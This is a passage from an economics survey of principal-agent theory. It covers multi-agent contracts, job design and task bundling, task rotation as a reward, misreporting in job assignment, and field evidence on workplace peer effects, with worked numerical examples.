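These methods assume that the principal sees all the candidates before she chooses. In *Online Multi-Agent Contracts* (2026), candidates arrive one at a time. A bonus that was enough to make an early recruit work may then no longer be enough once a substitute joins him. The paper's algorithm for candidates with small individual contributions offers each recruit twice the bonus he would need given the team when he arrives. Later hires may still leave some recruits unwilling to work, but the others achieve at least half of what the whole team would have achieved if everyone had worked.

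Spillovers also become less predictable when an agent can choose among several actions. If agents are substitutes and can only work or idle, dropping one never discourages the others. Feldman notes that with several actions, a pay cut for one agent can make another work less even though the project is submodular. For example, the agent with lower pay might switch to an action that takes less effort but duplicates his colleague's work.

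The same contract can also have several equilibria with very different profits. For submodular projects, *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (2024) gives a fast method for finding a contract that guarantees a fixed fraction of the best profit in every equilibrium. The method first finds a cheap contract and a set of actions that no agent wants to drop any part of, then slightly more than doubles every bonus. In any equilibrium of the new contract, the project's probability of success is at least half what the original actions would give, so the principal does not have to persuade the agents to choose the equilibrium she prefers.

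*One Action Too Many* (2025) shows that if a budget is added to this setting, no fast method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best profit, however small, for submodular projects. A fast method can still guarantee one when there is only a budget or only a choice of several actions. For XOS projects, Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues prove in *Equal-Pay Contracts* that a choice of several actions rules out such a guarantee even without a budget.

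## Should tasks be split between agents, bundled or shared?

So far the tasks have been fixed, and the principal has only decided whom to pay for them. She can also choose whether to give each agent one task, put several tasks into one job, or hold two agents responsible for the same result. Giving a task to one agent can change how another spends his time, so job design can cause effort spillovers too.

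### When a bonus pulls effort off other tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while critics expected teachers to neglect creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure.

In the main version of the model, an agent's cost of effort depends only on the total time he works. An extra hour on one task makes an hour on any other task more costly, so he puts his time wherever it earns him the most. An agent on a fixed salary will still work up to some limit and divide his time among tasks as the principal asks.

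Suppose two teachers each work 20 hours a week for a fixed salary. An hour of teaching basic skills is worth 30 euros to the school. An hour of teaching reasoning, which no test measures, is worth 50 euros, and the school can use 20 such hours a week. A bonus for test results would make a teacher work 24 hours, all on basic skills, and the school would have to pay the teacher 60 euros for the extra effort and risk.

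| Arrangement | Hours of basic skills | Hours of reasoning | Value minus extra pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both teach both subjects, fixed salaries | 20 | 20 | 1,600 |
| Both teach both subjects, test bonuses | 48 | 0 | 1,320 |
| One subject each, bonus for basic skills only | 24 | 20 | 1,660 |

The bonus does harm when both teachers teach reasoning, because it leads them to neglect those lessons. Once the second teacher takes over all the reasoning lessons, the school can safely use a bonus to make the first work harder.

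Some tasks cannot be split between agents. A builder remodelling a house controls both the finishing date, which the owner can measure, and his attention to detail, which she cannot. Holmström and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured part is essential, the builder should receive a fixed fee, even if he doesn't mind risk. They use this to explain why bonuses for finishing on time are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality, but rare in home remodelling.

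The answer changes if doing one task makes the other easier for the agent. If preparing lessons in basic skills also reduced the work of preparing lessons in reasoning, a test bonus would encourage both. Whether pupils benefit more from learning the two skills together has no similar effect on the best bonus, because it doesn't change how hard the lessons are to prepare.

A principal who cannot reward a task can also make the alternatives less attractive, such as by banning private business during working hours. Holmström and Milgrom predict stricter limits for a bureaucrat on a fixed salary than for a salesperson on commission, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to attend to the job. They cite Anderson and Schmittlein's research on electronics firms, where the difficulty of measuring individual sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own salespeople. This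 fits the theory, since an employer can hold down commissions and restrict outside work more easily than a client of an independent agent can. This evidence is indirect because it concerns who employs the salespeople, not how firms divide tasks among them.

### Which tasks belong in the same job

In the teaching example, one task has a usable measure and the other has none. Holmström and Milgrom reach a similar conclusion when the principal can measure every task, but with some error, and must use incentives to get the effort she wants.

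An agent will neglect any task that pays less per hour than his others, so every task in his job must pay the same for an extra hour. The cost of the risk he bears is proportional to the noise in the measure times the square of that reward rate. Suppose one job has a reward rate of 1 and another a rate of 3, and two equally long tasks have noise levels of 9 and 1. Putting the noisier task in the job with the lower rate gives a total risk cost proportional to 1² × 9 + 3² × 1 = 18. Swapping the tasks raises this to 1² × 1 + 3² × 9 = 82.

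Even identical agents should therefore have different jobs. If both worked equally hard, moving a little work to the agent with the easily measured tasks would barely change their total cost of effort. But it would allow weaker incentives on the hard-to-measure tasks, where agents must be paid more to bear the risk. The agent with those tasks ends up with less work and weaker incentives.

Holmström and Milgrom also find that two agents should never be responsible for the same task, because both would then bear its risk. They caution that their model assumes tasks are small and can be grouped as the principal likes, whereas speed and quality often belong to the same piece of work. The model also assumes that measurement errors are unrelated across tasks. If the errors in two tasks tend to move together, giving the tasks to different agents spreads the risk and lets the principal pay each agent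 based on performance relative to the other's.

### When agents should help each other

In *Incentives to Help in Multi-Agent Situations*, Itoh (1991) studies agents who can work on their own tasks and help with a colleague's. To encourage help, the principal has to tie an agent's pay to the colleague's result, which is the shared responsibility that Holmström and Milgrom reject.

In a companion paper, *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations* (1991), Itoh traces the disagreement mainly to the cost of effort. Suppose there are two tasks, each needing 10 units of effort, and luck on one is unrelated to luck on the other. In one version, an agent who puts effort e into a task bears a cost of e²/2 for that task, whatever else he does, while in the other his cost is half the square of his total effort. A unit of effort adds one unit to the measured result, so the agent's commission on each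 task must equal his marginal cost. The risk from each commission costs half the square of that commission.

| How effort becomes costly | One agent per task: effort cost + risk cost | Both agents share both tasks: effort cost + risk cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separately for each task (Itoh) | 100 + 100 | 50 + 50 |
| In total (Holmström and Milgrom) | 100 + 100 | 100 + 200 |

With separate costs, an agent who shares both tasks puts 5 units into each. His marginal cost on each task falls from 10 to 5, so the principal can halve the commission. With total costs, his marginal cost stays at 10 because his total effort is unchanged, so he needs a commission of 10 on each result.

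Help from one agent thus reduces the other's effort on his own task, from 10 units to 5. The principal gains from this apparent free-riding because the last few units were the most expensive to obtain. Itoh offers this as a reason to broaden monotonous jobs, where an hour of something new is less of a burden than another hour of the same work.

If the work consists of many small tasks, the principal can divide them between the agents without having them share any. Itoh assumes two large tasks, so sharing is the only way to spread the effort on each.

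In the journal article, Itoh shows that the principal wants either a clear division of labour or a substantial amount of help. A possible reason appears in the version with total costs, where an agent who already works 10 units on his own task needs a commission of 10 before he will help with his colleague's at all, and the risk from that commission costs 50. If each unit of effort he moves to his colleague's task is worth 10 more there, the gain exceeds the risk cost only when he moves more than 5 units, so the principal should ask for a lot of help or none. Ishihara (2017), in *Relational contracting and endogenous formation of teamwork*, finds the same pattern in relational contracts, which are informal agreements that the parties keep for the sake of their future dealings.

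Shared luck weakens the case for help, because the principal cannot both reward an agent for his colleague's success and use that success to filter out luck. Itoh proves that if the principal could otherwise keep the agents from sabotaging each other, help is best when the correlation between the two tasks' luck is below some threshold. In the example with separate costs, the threshold is about 0.78, on a scale from 0 (unrelated luck) to 1 (identical luck). If she cannot prevent sabotage, help is better at any correlation, because the two tasks are equally costly and equally easy to measure. When tasks differ enough in these respects, relative pay can be better despite the sabotage, especially if the agents are very risk-averse.

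In *Incentives for Helping on the Job* (1998), employees in Australian work groups reported less helping and more individual effort where promotion incentives were strong. Promotion is a form of relative pay, so this result is in the expected direction and supports the link between pay and help. But the data are self-reported, and workplaces with strong promotion incentives may differ in other ways.

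Itoh adds that a principal who wants agents to help each other should usually also want them to watch each other and agree between themselves who does what. This works if the agents have similar costs and attitudes to risk. Otherwise they may divide the work in a way that suits them but not the principal.

### Sharing responsibility to get better measures

Shared responsibility can be useful even if agents never help each other. In *Teams versus individual accountability*, Corts (2007) describes a firm with two salespeople and two customers. Each customer needs both selling and customer care, but the firm can measure only total sales to each customer.

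Suppose a unit of effort on any of these four tasks is worth 100 euros to the firm. A unit of selling raises recorded sales by 300, and a unit of care raises them by 100. Effort e on a task costs the agent 50e². The efficient effort is then 1 on every task, for a total surplus of 200.

If each salesperson has his own customer, the best commission is 40 per cent of sales. At that rate he chooses 1.2 units of selling and 0.4 units of care, and the surplus is 160. A different commission would change both efforts in the same direction, so it cannot correct the balance between them.

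The firm could instead have one person sell to both customers and the other care for both. It would pay the first a commission of a third on all sales and the second 100 per cent, then adjust their fixed pay to balance the books. Each would choose an effort of 1, and the surplus would be 200. Each person's pay would depend on two results instead of one, so the firm could set a separate rate for each task.

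The drawback is that each agent is exposed to luck with both customers. The table shows the surplus under the best commissions for different amounts that a risk-averse agent would pay to avoid bearing all the luck in one customer's sales.

| Cost of that risk to the agent | One customer each | Shared customers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 200 |
| 25 | 152 | 161 |
| 50 | 145 | 140 |
| 100 | 133 | 115 |

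Sharing is better below about 39 euros in this example. If selling and care affected recorded sales equally, sharing would never be better, because a single commission would give the right balance.

Corts's model can reverse Holmström and Milgrom's advice about grouping tasks. Suppose the firm measures the first customer's sales perfectly and has no useful measure of the second's. If one agent handles the first customer alone, his misplaced effort limits the surplus to 80. If the agents split the first customer's tasks, so that each has one task the firm can measure and one it can't, they produce a surplus of 100.

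The models' results differ for two reasons. Holmström and Milgrom give each task its own measure, so bonuses don't distort the effort of an agent whose tasks are all well measured. They also assume that an agent on a fixed salary does useful unmeasured work, while agents in Corts's model do nothing without a bonus. Separating the tasks becomes attractive again if a salaried agent would willingly look after the second customer but a commission on other work would distract him.

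Corts's general rule for agents who don't mind risk is that none should have more tasks than there are measures. With ten tasks and three measures, for example, the principal needs at least four agents. The measures must also respond differently to each of an agent's tasks, or she cannot tell those tasks apart.

Corts cites a study of American clothing manufacturers by Dunlop and Weil (1996). Of the firms with traditional assembly lines, 98 per cent paid individual piece rates and none used group incentives. Of the firms with team-based production, 80 per cent used group incentives and 30 per cent included individual piece rates. Among these firms, pay varied with job design, as the model predicts, but the figures do not show which combination is more productive.

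### One agent for the whole project

Limited liability gives the principal a different reason to put several tasks into one job. *Optimal Task Assignments* (Balmaceda, 2014) compares one agent who does every task with specialists who do one each, when pay can depend only on whether the whole project succeeds. The table applies the paper's formulas to the two-task projects from the first section, where effort on each task costs 6.

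| | Two specialists: bonuses | Two specialists: total expected pay | One agent: bonus | One agent: expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 15 each | 21 | 20 | 14 |
| Substitutes | 30 each | 42 | 30 | 21 |

If the tasks are complements, a specialist who idles still benefits from his colleague's work. An agent with both tasks has no colleague to rely on. If he idles on both, the chance of success falls from 0.7 to 0.1, so a bonus of 12 / 0.6 = 20 is enough to make him work. Idling on just one task would save him 6 but reduce his expected bonus by 0.4 × 20 = 8. He also doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do, so the principal avoids the bonuses of about 45 that were needed to rule out idling with two agents.

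When the tasks are substitutes, the agent is tempted to do one and skip the other. The second task adds only 0.2 to the chance of success, so he needs a bonus of 30, the same as a specialist, but the principal pays it once instead of twice. She wants both tasks done if success is worth more than 67.50, compared with 172.50 if she hires two specialists.

Balmaceda cites a related result by Laux (2001) for tasks with separate measures. In the second section's example of two projects with unrelated luck, each project succeeds with probability 0.6 if its agent works and 0.3 if he idles. Two agents on independent pay expect 12 each, 24 in total. One agent who runs both projects and is paid only if both succeed needs a bonus of about 44.44, which gives him expected pay of 16. The principal can use the threat of losing the reward for one project to motivate work on the other.

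These savings depend on how much work one person can take on. Balmaceda assumes that a second task costs an agent no more than the first. In the two-task projects, hiring one agent remains cheaper than hiring two until the second task costs him more than 12, twice a specialist's cost, whether the tasks are complements or substitutes. Balmaceda finds that if no agent can handle all the tasks, the principal should use as few agents as possible.

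Balmaceda also argues that specialists may be better when success is worth too little to justify effort on every task. An agent who holds a set of complementary tasks works on all of them or none, whereas with specialists the principal can pay for only some. In the complements project, specialists never have this advantage, because paying one agent for both tasks becomes profitable once success is worth more than 23.33, but paying a lone specialist requires a value above 45. The same holds for any number of identical complementary tasks in this model, since whenever paying for some of the tasks is profitable, having one agent do them all is more profitable. This exception therefore seems less important than the paper suggests.

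### Keeping a spillover inside the job

Job boundaries also determine whose pay suffers when work is careless. On an assembly line with individual piece rates, a worker who hurries can leave problems for the next person without losing pay. Corts describes two papers on how firms can avoid this. Hemmer (1995) considers replacing an assembly line with production teams. Besanko, Régibeau and Rockett (2005) consider organising a firm by product line instead of by function, such as manufacturing or marketing. In both cases, people's pay depends on the combined result, so those who cause a spillover also bear its consequences.

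Suppose a worker can spend one extra minute on a part and save the next worker three, which the next worker could use to produce more. If each is paid a piece rate for his own output, the first worker has no reason to do it. If he did both steps himself, he would gain two minutes. In a two-person team that splits its output equally, his half of the benefit is worth one and a half minutes, so he makes the effort. In a team of four, his share is worth only three-quarters of a minute, so he doesn't. A team therefore has to include the people a worker affects but be small enough for his share to matter.

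Instead of paying larger bonuses to agents who make their colleagues' work easier, as Edmans and colleagues recommend, the principal may be able to put the affected tasks in the same job. The agent then has a reason to consider how much effort those tasks take.

### Choosing a design

| Circumstance | Design it favours |
|---|---|
| Agents willingly do some unmeasured work, but bonuses for other tasks would distract them | Separate jobs for easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks |
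| An essential unmeasured task is inseparable from a measured one | One job with a fixed salary |
| Large tasks become more tiring the longer one person does them, and their luck is largely unrelated | Agents who help with each other's tasks |
| Each measure mixes several tasks in the wrong proportions, and agents tolerate risk well | Shared responsibility for several results |
| Limited liability makes bonuses expensive, and one person can manage the work | One agent with all the tasks |
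| Work on one task affects the cost or quality of another | Both tasks in one job, or in a small team |
| Tasks share the same luck, and agents cannot interfere with each other | Separate tasks with relative pay |

More than one row can apply to the same workplace. A principal who wants to separate tasks by how easily she can measure them should first find out what her agents do without a bonus. If they neglect the unmeasured tasks even then, putting those tasks in a separate job on a fixed salary will not get them done. Before she bundles or shares tasks, she needs to know whether switching tasks relieves an agent or only lengthens his day. She might learn this by rotating a few people between tasks first.

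## Can being given a task, or spared one, serve as the reward?

Many principals cannot pay bonuses but still decide who does what. For example, a hospital manager who has no money to reward a doctor for running a night shift well can spare him the next one.

Ji and Vong ask how much a principal can achieve with this reward alone. In each period she gives one unpleasant task to one of n identical agents. Everyone sees who has the task and whether the result is good or bad, but only the agent knows whether he worked. The chance of a good result is p if he works and q if he shirks. Compared with working, an agent gains s by shirking and r by resting while someone else has the task. As before, δ is the value today of a euro received next period. The principal wants whoever has the task to work every time.

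### The incentive and rivalry constraints

An agent who shirks gains s today but makes a good result less likely by p − q. Let G be the amount by which a good result improves his future, valued from next period. He works only if

δ(p − q)G ≥ s

This is the incentive constraint. There are no bonuses, so G can only come from rest, and the agent must therefore expect to have the task less often, or later, after a good result than after a bad one.

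The rivalry constraint limits how much rest the principal can promise. In each period one agent has the task and the other n − 1 rest, so the agents' total gain from rest is (n − 1)r whatever she decides, and giving one agent more rest means giving at least one other less. With a single agent, G would be zero and he would always shirk. The principal cannot let every agent rest, whereas one who pays bonuses could reward every agent who succeeds.

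### Keep him after a failure, relieve him after a success

Ji and Vong find that the best rule is a simple rotation. An agent keeps the task until he produces a good result, then goes to the back of the queue and rests until every other agent has also produced one. The principal can choose any order for the first round but must keep to it afterwards.

If any rule can get every agent to work, this one can. Suppose the temptation to shirk is as strong as any rule can overcome. The principal then needs the harshest punishment for a bad result, which is to give the agent the task again at once, and the greatest reward for a good one, which is to let him rest until everyone else has succeeded. If she let one agent rest longer, another would have to return to the task early, and his reward would be too small to make him work. Incentives strong enough for this case are also strong enough when the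 temptation is weaker.

The rule does not compare agents with each other. If the principal instead kept a running score of everyone's good and bad results and gave the task to whoever had the lowest score, an agent's workload would depend partly on his colleagues' luck, from which she can learn nothing about his effort in this model. She also should not pick the next agent at random from those resting, because an agent she had just relieved might have to return after a single period.

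The principal does not need to bind herself to the rotation. She expects the same results whoever has the task, so she never gains by breaking the rule. This depends on the agents being equally able. If a bad result suggested that an agent was incapable, she would rather give the task to someone else, and an agent could escape the task by doing it badly. Ji and Vong recognise that doubts about ability would weaken the punishment and leave that case to future research.

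They suggest the rotation resembles existing practice. Hospitals often keep junior doctors on intensive shifts when complications arise, and sales representatives tend to keep a difficult account until they resolve it. But organisations usually have operational reasons for this, such as continuity of care, so the examples don't show that anyone adopted the practice for its incentives.

### How much temptation can two agents resist?

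With two agents, the rotation passes the task to the other agent after each good result. Suppose both agents work whenever they have the task. Let A be the present and future value to the agent who has it, and R the present and future value to the agent who is resting.

1. The agent with the task gains nothing today. He rests next period with probability p and keeps the task otherwise, so A = δ[pR + (1 − p)A].
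2. The resting agent gains r today. He gets the task next period if his colleague succeeds, so R = r + δ[pA + (1 − p)R].
3. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives R − A = r / (1 − δ + 2δp). This is G, because a good result puts the agent in the resting position and a bad one leaves him with the task.
4. Putting G into the incentive constraint gives

s/r ≤ δ(p − q) / (1 − δ + 2δp)

For δ = 0.9, p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, the limit is 0.45 / 1.54, or about 0.29, so both agents will work if shirking is worth at most 29 per cent as much to them as resting. Ji and Vong's formula for n agents gives the same condition when n = 2.

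Below the limit, the principal has other options. If s/r is 0.20, for example, she need only relieve an agent after 13 per cent of his good results, chosen at random. But if s/r were actually 0.21, the agents would shirk at 13 per cent, and she would need about 14 per cent. The full rotation works in both cases even if she doesn't know the exact temptation, which is Ji and Vong's practical argument for it.

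A larger team strengthens incentives because each success earns a longer rest. Let x = δp / (1 − δ + δp), which is the value today of a euro that arrives in the period after the current agent's first good result. Ji and Vong's condition for n agents can then be written as

s/r ≤ [(p − q) / p] × x(1 − xⁿ⁻¹) / (1 − xⁿ)

| Number of agents | Largest s/r at which all agents work |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 |
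| 3 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.52 |
| Very many | 0.55 |

The first few added agents bring most of the benefit, because agents discount the later periods of a long rest. The model leaves out the cost of employing more people. A principal with ten agents has nine of them resting from this task at any time, so she needs other work for them.

### Can better detection of effort backfire?

Judging by the incentive constraint, the principal should make good results depend more on effort. It always helps to lower q, the chance that a shirking agent gets a good result, for example by tracking progress. The principal can also raise p, the chance that a working agent gets a good result, for example by giving agents more discretion, which improves results only if they use it well. Ji and Vong call this better detection of effort, and warn that it may backfire when the task is unpleasant, because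 if every agent succeeds more often, each gets the task again sooner and has less rest in between.

Suppose two agents gain 10 from resting and 1 from shirking, with δ and q as before.

| | p = 0.80 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of relief (G) | 6.49 | 5.52 |
| Value needed to make an agent work | 2.22 | 1.71 |
| Margin | 4.27 | 3.82 |
| Largest gain from shirking that agents would resist | 2.92 | 3.23 |

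Ji and Vong measure the scope for incentives by the margin, which does fall. But agents work as long as the margin is not negative, and the last row shows they can now resist a greater temptation. The same is true for any number of agents, because both (p − q)/p and the term containing x in the general condition increase with p, so the limit on s/r always rises. Within this model, better detection of effort therefore never makes a working agent start to shirk. A smaller margin would matter only if something outside the model, such as an unexpected cost of handing over the task, reduced the value of relief by a fixed amount.

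### Equal agents, unequal workloads

The rotation treats identical agents differently. With three agents, δ = 0.9 and p = 0.8, the agent who has the task expects to do 38 per cent of the future work, the next in line 33 per cent and the one who has just finished 29 per cent. These shares give more weight to work that comes sooner. If the first two agents each succeed at their first attempt, they have identical records, but the second can then expect a longer rest.

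Ji and Vong call this discriminatory and relate it to Winter's finding that identical agents may need unequal bonuses. The inequality here is milder because it concerns only when the agents work. Each of the three gets a turn in the top position, whereas an agent on Winter's lower bonus does not. Over a long enough period each does a third of the work, and if δ were 0.99 their expected shares would be 33.8, 33.3 and 32.9 per cent.

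Nor is the inequality always necessary. For two agents, Ji and Vong describe a rule that gives the task to whichever agent had the worse result the last time he did it, and tosses a coin if their latest results match. Agents with the same record then always have the same prospects. Because the coin may send a successful agent straight back to the task, or relieve one who has failed, the incentive is weaker. The limit becomes

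s/r ≤ δ(p − q) / [2(1 − δ + δp)]

which is about 0.27 in the example instead of 0.29. A principal who cares about equal treatment gives up little here unless the temptation is close to the maximum.

Secrecy removed the need for a ranking with the bonuses of Halac and colleagues, but it does not do so here. The rotation remains the best rule even if resting agents cannot see who has the task or how it turned out, and do not know how many colleagues they have. This could apply to a delivery platform that assigns routes to drivers who never meet.

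Some ways of strengthening incentives also increase inequality. Making rest more pleasant widens the gap between every pair of positions in the queue. Hiring more agents narrows the gap between any two given positions but widens it between the best and worst positions. Reducing the gain from shirking, or making shirking easier to detect, leaves workloads unchanged because nobody shirks under the rotation. Ji and Vong therefore favour these last two measures if the principal also cares about inequality.

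### When agents want the task

Some assignments are rewards, such as a prestigious client or a good sales territory. Suppose an agent without the task is now worse off by r per period than one who has it and works. The best rule is then the reverse of the first. The principal lets an agent keep the task after a good result and takes it away after a bad one. An agent who loses the task gets it back only after every other agent has had it and produced a bad result.

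For two agents the condition becomes

s/r ≤ δ(p − q) / (1 + δ − 2δp)

With the same numbers, the limit for a desirable task is about 0.98, more than three times as high as for an unpleasant one. When p is 0.8, an agent who loses a desirable task waits an average of five periods for his colleague to fail, while an agent who escapes an unpleasant task rests for an average of only 1.25 periods until his colleague succeeds. With two agents, a desirable task gives the stronger incentive whenever p is above one half.

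Better detection of effort now strengthens incentives without shortening anything the agents value. As p rises, colleagues fail less often, so an agent who loses the task stays without it for longer. Ji and Vong suggest that this is one reason organisations invest heavily in measuring performance in prestigious roles, but rely on staffing policies and detecting shirking for unpleasant ones. Better detection also increases the inequality between the agent who has the task and those waiting for it.

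The principal needs more information if she assigns a desirable and an unpleasant task at the same time. If both agents succeed, each has earned the desirable task for the next period, but only one can have it. Ji and Vong show that with three agents she may have to settle such conflicts by a lottery. The odds depend on how well each task reveals effort and on what the agents gain from shirking and resting, so no single rule works in every case where some rule would work.

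### Favourites, when the principal can also pay

Ji and Vong's principal takes a desirable task away from an agent as soon as he fails. If she can also pay him, letting him keep the task may be better. Andrews and Barron (2016), in *The Allocation of Future Business*, study a firm that chooses one of several suppliers for each order. The suppliers' productivity changes over time, and several may tie for the highest. The firm and a supplier can promise each other bonuses and fines, but they cannot write a contract that depends on output. Each supplier sees only his own dealings with the firm, so if the firm breaks a promise to one, it loses that supplier's future work, but the others don't punish it.

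A supplier will believe a promised bonus only if the firm would rather pay it than lose him. Suppose each of his orders creates a surplus of 10 and δ is 0.9. If he can expect half of all future orders, they are worth 10 × ½ × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 45 today, and the firm would never pay him a bonus above 45. If success raised his share to three-quarters, the limit would be 67.50. The firm can therefore make a larger bonus credible by promising him more work after a success.

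Andrews and Barron's rule gives each order to the most productive supplier and breaks ties in favour of the one who succeeded most recently. If productivity doesn't vary too widely, the rule achieves full efficiency whenever any rule can. It also requires less patience from firms and suppliers to do so than any rule that considers only current productivity. A favoured supplier keeps his position however often he fails, until a more productive rival receives an order and succeeds. The firm doesn't need to withdraw work after a failure because it can punish the supplier with lower payments instead.

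Andrews and Barron cite case studies that fit this pattern. In the 1980s, Toyota favored suppliers that had performed well. Companies such as Honda respond to poor performance with close scrutiny, extra shifts and faster delivery schedules before they withdraw business. A simpler explanation for these practices could be that a firm keeps a supplier that performs poorly because a replacement would be expensive to find and train.

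Board (2011), in *Relational Contracts and the Value of Loyalty*, shows that new relationships can be costly even without such search or training. The principal would like to trade with different agents over time, but agents can behave opportunistically once a deal is under way, which lets them keep part of the surplus. Each new relationship therefore has a fixed cost. The best contract divides agents into insiders, with whom the principal trades efficiently, and outsiders, against whom she is biased. She will keep to this contract without outside enforcement if she is patient enough.

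Neither kind of loyalty appears in Ji and Vong's rotation, where every agent who succeeds eventually returns to the task. They attribute the difference to the other models' payments and visible differences between agents that change over time. Where neither is present, a manager should therefore rotate an attractive assignment instead of leaving it with a favourite who keeps failing.

### Lying to avoid a job or to win it

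In the models so far, the principal knows how burdensome the task is for each agent. If only the agent knows, the principal has to ask, and the agent's answer will depend on what he gains if someone else gets the job. *Optimal Job Assignment With Spillover Effects*, a 2025 article in Naval Research Logistics by Fu, Chen and colleagues, studies a principal who assigns one job that also affects the agents who don't get it.

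Suppose two departments need a shared database and one has to run it. Each department's cost of running it is either 1 or 5, and only that department knows which. The department that runs it gains 10 minus its cost. The principal gives the job to the department that reports the lower cost, and tosses a coin if the reports match. The table shows how the outcome depends on the benefit to the other department. The figures are illustrative.

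| Benefit to the other department | Who wants the job | Reports without payments | Payment that makes honesty worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both low-cost and high-cost departments | Everyone claims a low cost | The department with the job pays the other 2.50 |
| 8 | Only low-cost departments | Honest | None needed |
| 10 | Neither | Everyone claims a high cost | The other department pays the one with the job 1.50 |

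In the first row, each department exaggerates its suitability to win the job. In the last row, each would rather free-ride on the other's work, so it hides how easily it could do the job. In both cases, the principal learns nothing from the reports. If one department has a low cost and the other a high one, the job goes to the high-cost department in half of the coin flips, and each such mistake wastes 4.

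Fu and colleagues call these two forces the winning effect and the free-riding effect. They find that if one effect dominates and the principal cannot use payments, agents have a reason to lie and the assignment cannot be efficient. With payments, an efficient assignment is always possible. A principal who wants to maximise her own revenue should design the assignment to discourage free-riding. In the example, the principal could choose the right payment because she knew the two possible costs and what the database was worth to each department. Without that knowledge, she might set the payment too low to change anyone's report, or so high that departments lied in the opposite direction.

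An agent can also avoid his next task by hiding that he has finished the last one. Frug, Eliaz and Fershtman study this problem in *Clerks*, where idle time is the only reward. If agents are slow, a simple rotation achieves the highest possible output. If they are more productive, the best schedule alternates between phases in which agents delay reporting finished work and phases in which they do not. A likely reason is that productive colleagues soon finish their own tasks, so an agent who reports promptly gets little idle time in return.

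Rotation can also encourage honesty without depending on results. Prescott and Townsend (2003), in *Mechanism Design and Assignment Models*, study projects on which something unexpected happens partway through. If the people on a project can freely report what happened, moving them to other projects gets them to report honestly in almost every setting the paper considers. If they cannot report it, long-term assignments are usually better. Rotation that ignores results would not motivate anyone in Ji and Vong's model, where an agent works only if he knows that his own result will affect how soon he gets the task again.

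Reassigning people is harder when they are not interchangeable. In Fershtman's *Dynamic Delegation* (2017), agents differ in ability, and each has private information about how well he suits the current project. The principal can assign every project to the best-suited agent only if specialisation does not exceed a certain threshold. Above it, she presumably cannot credibly threaten to give a specialist's future projects to someone else.

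*Reforming Rotations* studies how a principal could account for agents' preferences when she can estimate their performance but cannot observe which tasks they like. The best mechanism resembles a market in which agents with personal budgets trade tasks. In simulations of assigning cases to child-protection investigators, it reduced unnecessary foster placements by up to 14 per cent, as well as missed cases of maltreatment and total placements. An agency would achieve these gains only if its investigators chose cases as the model predicts and handled them as well as their records suggest.

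## How large are effort spillovers in real workplaces?

Field studies test which of the effort spillovers in these models occur in workplaces and measure how large they are. Most use records the workplace already keeps, such as scanner data from supermarket tills, to find out how one person's output changes when something about a colleague changes.

### Why a colleague's influence is hard to measure

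Two cashiers at neighbouring tills may speed up and slow down together without influencing each other, for example because both hurry when the shop fills up. Economists call a shared cause like this a common shock.

People who work side by side may also be alike because a manager put them together or because they chose each other. This selection problem affects studies of pay too, because a new pay scheme can change who works at a firm. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2004), in *Relative and Absolute Incentives*, cite Lazear's study of workers who fitted car windscreens. Their productivity rose by 44 per cent after the firm moved from fixed wages to piece rates, but about half of the rise came from turnover.

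Mutual influence causes another error, known as the reflection problem. Suppose two workers' efforts vary equally, each adds 0.2 units of effort for every extra unit the other adds, and nothing else links them. A researcher who compares their efforts at the same moment will estimate a response of about 0.38, nearly twice the true one, because the comparison also picks up influence in the other direction. She can avoid most of this error by replacing the colleague's current output with his usual productivity, measured at other times, which gives 0.21 in this example. *Peer Effects in the Workplace* (Cornelissen, Dustmann and Schönberg, 2016) uses this approach to study wages.

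Estimates of peer effects can be biased even when peers are assigned at random, because nobody can be his own peer (Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo 2009, *Peer Effects in the Workplace*). Suppose a tournament randomly pairs four golfers with abilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The best golfer's partner has an average ability of 2, and the worst golfer's partner an average of 3. Good players therefore tend to have weaker partners, which makes strong partners appear to harm performance. Researchers can correct this bias by controlling for the average ability of everyone with whom a player could have been paired.

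Even a study that avoids all these errors may not measure the effect a principal needs to know. Many studies measure how a faster colleague nearby affects workers. A principal who is about to reassign a task needs to know how workers respond when a colleague's work changes, and that effect may be different.

### When colleagues can see each other

Mas and Moretti (2009), in *Peers at Work*, found that supermarket cashiers work faster when a highly productive colleague joins the shift, even though they have an incentive to free-ride. Customers join the shortest queue, so a cashier who slows down leaves more of them to his colleagues, and he earns the same hourly wage either way.

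The working-paper version of Mas and Moretti's study followed 370 cashiers in six American shops for two years and measured how many items each scanned per second in every ten-minute period. The shops fixed shifts two weeks ahead and staggered them, so a cashier's colleagues changed during the day for reasons that had little to do with how busy the shop was. When his colleagues' average usual speed rose by 10 per cent, a cashier scanned about 1.7 per cent faster. Colleagues who were due to arrive ten minutes later had no effect on him, which makes it less likely that a shock common to all the cashiers explains the result.

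The layout of the tills helped to show why cashiers responded to a fast newcomer, because a cashier can see some colleagues while others can see him. Cashiers sped up when a fast newcomer could see them, but not when they could only see the newcomer. If the newcomer's example had inspired them, the pattern would have been the reverse, so Mas and Moretti attribute the effect to social pressure. They also found that any newcomer, fast or slow, sped up the cashiers he could see and slowed down the ones he could not, so peer pressure and free-riding occurred in the same shop at the same time.

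Slow cashiers responded most, while fast ones rarely slowed down beside slow colleagues. The chain could therefore gain by mixing fast and slow cashiers on every shift. Mas and Moretti estimate that the best mix would raise productivity by 0.2 per cent and save 124,000 hours of work a year, worth about $2.5 million. Higher wages might offset some of that saving, since cashiers presumably value choosing their own shifts.

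*How Peer Pressure Does the Manager's Dirty Work*, from Smith School of Business, describes a study in which call handlers took 7 per cent more calls when colleagues occupied both adjacent desks. The effect was stronger when supervisors sat farther away, so peer pressure seems to matter most where a manager is not already watching. This estimate compares having neighbours with having none, so it can't be compared directly with the effect of a faster neighbour on a cashier.

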